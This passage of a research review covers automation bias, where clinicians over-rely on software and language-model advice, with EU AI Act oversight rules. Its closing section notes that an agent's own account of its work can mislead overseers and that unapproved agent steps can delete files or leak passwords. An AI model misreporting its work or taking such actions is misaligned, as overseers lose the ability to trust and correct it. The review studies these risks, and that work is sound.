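The complexity of a scenario made no significant difference to automation bias. Simple scenarios contained three medicines and three other facts, such as allergies or test results, while complex ones contained eight medicines and nine other facts. With faulty alerts, students missed the danger in 79% of simple scenarios and 75% of complex ones. They also missed it in 79% of scenarios when they were interrupted with a dose calculation.

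Lyell and colleagues suggested that the complex scenarios may not have been hard enough, since students without alerts missed nearly as many dangers in the simple scenarios (46%) as in the complex ones (48%). The interruptions may also have been too mild, because students had plenty of time and could see their half-finished orders on the screen when they returned.

The paper on the prescribing experiment contrasts its result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex. In that experiment, the simpler displays were gauges with the danger zones marked, while the complex one showed raw numbers whose limits people had to remember, which made each check harder. The prescribing experiment gave students more medicines to check, but they could look up each one in the same way. The two results are compatible if the difficulty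 of each check matters more than the number of checks.

### Cognitive load and checking

Two later analyses of the prescribing experiment, both reported in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), cast further doubt on the idea that strained attention causes these errors. The first found that students did experience the complex scenarios as more demanding, even though the extra load didn't increase errors. It also found that students who missed dangers experienced less cognitive load than those who caught them. They may have had less to think about because they left the checking to the software, in which case low effort was part of the over-reliance.

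The second analysis used logs of when students opened the drug reference. They opened it at least once in 65% of scenarios, and 11 of the 120 students never opened it. In the scenarios where they used it, they spent 34% of their time reading it with no alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. Every student worked under all three conditions, so the software probably caused this drop in checking.

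When alerts were faulty, students were also less likely to open the page on the dangerous medicine, and those who didn't open it missed the danger more often. It is less certain that skipping the page caused them to miss the danger, because students who look things up may also be more careful in other ways.

Students in complex scenarios spent 20% of their time on the reference, compared with 34% in simple ones, even though they had more medicines to check. But they opened the page on the dangerous medicine about as often as students in simple ones, which may be why complexity didn't affect their errors.

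Students often made mistakes even after opening the right page. Among those who opened it, 46% missed the danger when the alerts were faulty, and a similar share followed a false alert after opening the page that contradicted it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Automation bias can explain only part of it, because 35% of students who opened the right page missed the danger even when they had no alerts.

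## Which remedies work, and what this means for human oversight of AI

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found some evidence for seven ways to reduce automation bias. Two are training users and holding them accountable, and the other five change how the system presents its advice. Each of those five is supported by a single study, and only one of those studies was in medicine. Recent experiments with language models suggest that training leaves much of the bias in place, and that explanations and citations may sometimes make it worse. This matters beyond medicine because laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people to catch an AI system's mistakes.

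### Accountability and training

Two studies in the review found that people who expected to answer for their decisions checked the computer more carefully and made fewer errors as a result. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring software, describes a similar result from flight simulations, where holding people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had less success with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Varying how accountable the pilots were made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and such pilots may simply be more careful people. Doctors are already accountable for their patients, so a hospital may gain little from making them more accountable.

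The evidence on training is mixed. One study in the review found that training helped people recognise the system's errors, particularly commission errors, while another, Mosier (2001), suggested that it had no effect. In another flight simulation, described in *Check the box!*, participants who learned about automation bias and were urged to verify the system did better than a control group. The medical students in the prescribing experiment were also told to check but still made many errors.

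Training reduced complacency more clearly, in three studies. This may be because complacent people often don't look at all, and it is easier to teach people when to look than how to judge what they see.

### Changing how the system gives advice

The five design measures in Goddard's account are:

- **Explaining the system's reasoning.** Goddard cites Dzindolet's 2003 experiments, in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs, as evidence that this makes reliance more appropriate. But students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more even when it didn't deserve it.
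- **Making advice less prominent.** In Berner's study of diagnostic software, residents were more likely to follow wrong suggestions that had a prominent place on the screen.
- **Showing less detail.** Yeh (2001), a study of military target detection, found that too much on-screen detail made people less cautious. More realistic scenes seemed to make them more cautious.
- **Updating the system's confidence.** McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots relied on an aid more appropriately when it showed a current confidence level with each piece of advice instead of one fixed figure.
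- **Giving information instead of commands.** Sarter (2001), another study of pilots, suggested that imperfect advice does less harm when the display shows the state of the aircraft than when it tells the pilot what to do. A command removes a step of the pilot's own reasoning.

A measure that makes people ignore the system will reduce automation bias but may leave patients worse off. Making advice less prominent has this problem. Residents in Berner's study also made better use of a correct diagnosis when it was near the top of the program's list, so this change would probably reduce the benefit as well as the harm.

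Updated confidence levels look more promising because they give people a reason to trust some advice more than other advice. Suppose a program makes 10 errors in 100 cases and marks 20 cases as uncertain. If 8 of the errors are among those 20, a doctor who checks only the uncertain cases will see most of the errors. If the confidence levels are unrelated to accuracy, those 20 cases will contain about 2 errors, and the doctor may be falsely reassured about the other 8.

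Two further measures increased vigilance in complacency experiments: handing a task back to the person from time to time (adaptive task allocation) and varying the system's reliability. A hospital could try adaptive task allocation, but it would be unlikely to make its software less reliable on purpose. Moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen did not affect complacency in Singh (1997).

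### Physicians with training in AI

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors could cope with a language model's errors. The 44 participants, all doctors registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

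Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages include the three cases the researchers did not alter. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted it.

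Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to automation bias, but the trial can't measure how much the training helped because everyone had taken the course. No group worked without the model, so part of the gap between the groups reflects good advice that the second group missed, and the harm compared with no advice could be smaller than the gap.

Language models may also be harder to doubt than older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes answers seem more reliable than they are, although none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

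### Explanations and citations

Many studies since 2012 have tested whether people will spot a system's mistakes if they can see its reasoning. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical or overly simple explanations could even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

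Romeo and Conti thought getting users to verify the advice themselves was more promising, and suggested designing explanations to prompt this. That fits the idea of verification complexity, since an explanation should help most when it makes a wrong answer easier to detect. But Romeo and Conti treated automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so their review can't show whether the two need different remedies.

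Citations should be a good kind of explanation because a doctor can check whether the source supports the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this with CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and made a final choice.

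Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong before | 110 | 105 |

The 23 changes from right to wrong make up 3.1% of the 736 decisions, a lower rate than in Goddard's experiment or the earlier studies. But CORA was wrong in only about one decision in eight, which limited how often wrong advice could cause such a change. Six of the 23 changes happened when CORA's answer was right, so wrong advice can't explain them.

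The more useful figures cover the cases in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| | All cases | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

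Physicians almost always kept a right answer when the citations looked unconvincing, but gave it up about two times in three when at least one looked convincing. They did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but contained nothing that settled the question.

Chanda and colleagues describe this reliance as discriminating rather than as automation bias, which they would expect to lead physicians to accept nearly all wrong advice. Their description seems fair, because the physicians switched to correct advice 64% of the time and to wrong advice 35% of the time, whereas Goddard's GPs accepted good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

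But near-total acceptance is a much stricter test for automation bias than the one in the 2012 review, which would count any case where someone abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after advice. By the review's standard, the physicians still showed some bias. They read the evidence rather than simply skipping the check, and found it convincing, but the evidence came from the same system as the answer.

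The effect of the citations is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The 34.8% is based on only 23 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer plausible may have rated them more generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, evidence that only matches the topic, evidence that contradicts them, or no evidence.

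The study may also overstate how carefully physicians check in everyday practice, because it made them rate every passage before continuing. In a busy clinic, many would probably glance at the citations and move on.

### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements, short of a ban, to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI that forms part of certain regulated products. Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

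- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene or stop the system

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules for the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products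 under Annex I, which probably includes much diagnostic software.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They cite Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's review to define it. The Act requires companies to make awareness of the bias possible but does not explicitly require them to reduce it, and Laux and Ruschemeier worry that many will treat this as a duty to include a warning. They argue that Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that work, because it requires oversight to be effective.

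The evidence on training and instructions supports their worry. Awareness may help a little, as in the flight simulation, but it is a weak remedy by itself.

The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but how tired or busy the overseers are depends on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this plausibly includes a duty to address automation bias.

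Enforcing any of this will be hard. One wrong decision doesn't show that someone was biased, because people make mistakes without AI too, and often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert testimony, perhaps with time stamps that show how quickly overseers approved each decision. They also see a risk that overseers will overcorrect and reject good output, harming the people affected by those decisions.

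For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In the flight simulation described in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Those crews made decisions together, so separate checks could work better. But two people who both see the system's answer first may well make the same mistake.

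### How much a human check adds

Critics of human oversight argue that a person who nominally approves every decision may catch few errors while making the arrangement look safe. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from three case studies that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors.

In Chanda's data, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of these before they saw CORA's, but in only 31 afterwards. By this rough calculation, they caught about a third of the system's errors as overseers, but would have caught about half by relying on their own judgement.

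The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "defence-in-depth", a common approach to AI safety in which several independent layers of protection make up for flaws in any one of them. A human check is an obvious layer to include. But if the overseer sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement, the check is no longer independent of the AI, and the two will tend to fail on the same cases.

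The physicians also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. Overall, CORA alone would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians with CORA's help. Medical Economics describes a similar pattern in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, where teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. One reason it gives is algorithm aversion, people's tendency to override a program even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are.

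In defense of decision support, clinicians who use it usually do better than those who don't, as most studies in the 2012 review also found. With CORA, the physicians corrected almost five answers for every one they changed from right to wrong. That is a large gain if the realistic alternative is a doctor working alone. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what a doctor adds in practice, such as examining the patient and noticing that the written history is wrong.

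These positions are compatible because they compare the doctor and the AI with different alternatives. Advice can make a doctor more accurate overall but a poor safeguard against the AI's errors. A regulator who counts on doctors to catch those errors needs evidence of how well they do so, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinician and system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong.

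Better design could strengthen the check. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn users when the search found little, show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its topic, and require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer.

Another option is to record the clinician's answer before showing the software's suggestion, then send disagreements to a second person who has seen neither answer. In Chanda's study, this would have flagged at least 48 of CORA's 92 errors. It would also have added considerable work, since at least 219 of the 736 decisions (30%) would have needed a second look. Many doctors would object to answering every question first.

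### From clinical advice to AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing software or managing files, with limited human direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are much harder to oversee than a system that produces one answer. The user has to pursue a task while judging the agent's plans, tool use and results, which often arrive faster than anyone can read them. Users who must repeatedly approve the next step develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

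Mitchell and colleagues also describe experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time, people who delegate the work may lose the skills they need to check it. The paper proposes pausing at important points, rotating overseers, and setting aside time for people to practise the task themselves. It is a position paper, so it does not test these measures.

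Studies of clinical advice support the general concern about automation bias, but their figures can't be applied to AI agents. The doctors in these studies usually judged one recommendation at a time and could compare it with independent evidence, such as the ECG tracing. Someone supervising an agent may have to rely on the agent's own account of its work, which Mitchell and colleagues warn can be misleading. Chanda's physicians were closer to this position, because their evidence came from the system they were checking.

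Error rates also differ. CORA was wrong in about 12% of decisions, and the researchers in the AI-literacy trial planted errors in half of one group's recommendations. A useful agent might take thousands of harmless steps before a damaging one. The complacency experiments on very reliable systems are probably a better guide to such rare errors than the 26% figure, although most involved people watching simple instruments.

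Omission errors may be the larger danger with agents. If an agent asks for approval only at certain steps, the overseer may never look at the others, and a deleted file or leaked password can cause harm before anyone reads the log. Clinical experiments in which a person approves or rejects visible advice provide little evidence of how often this would happen. An organisation could measure it by planting mistakes in an agent's work, including in steps that need no approval, and counting how many its overseers find.
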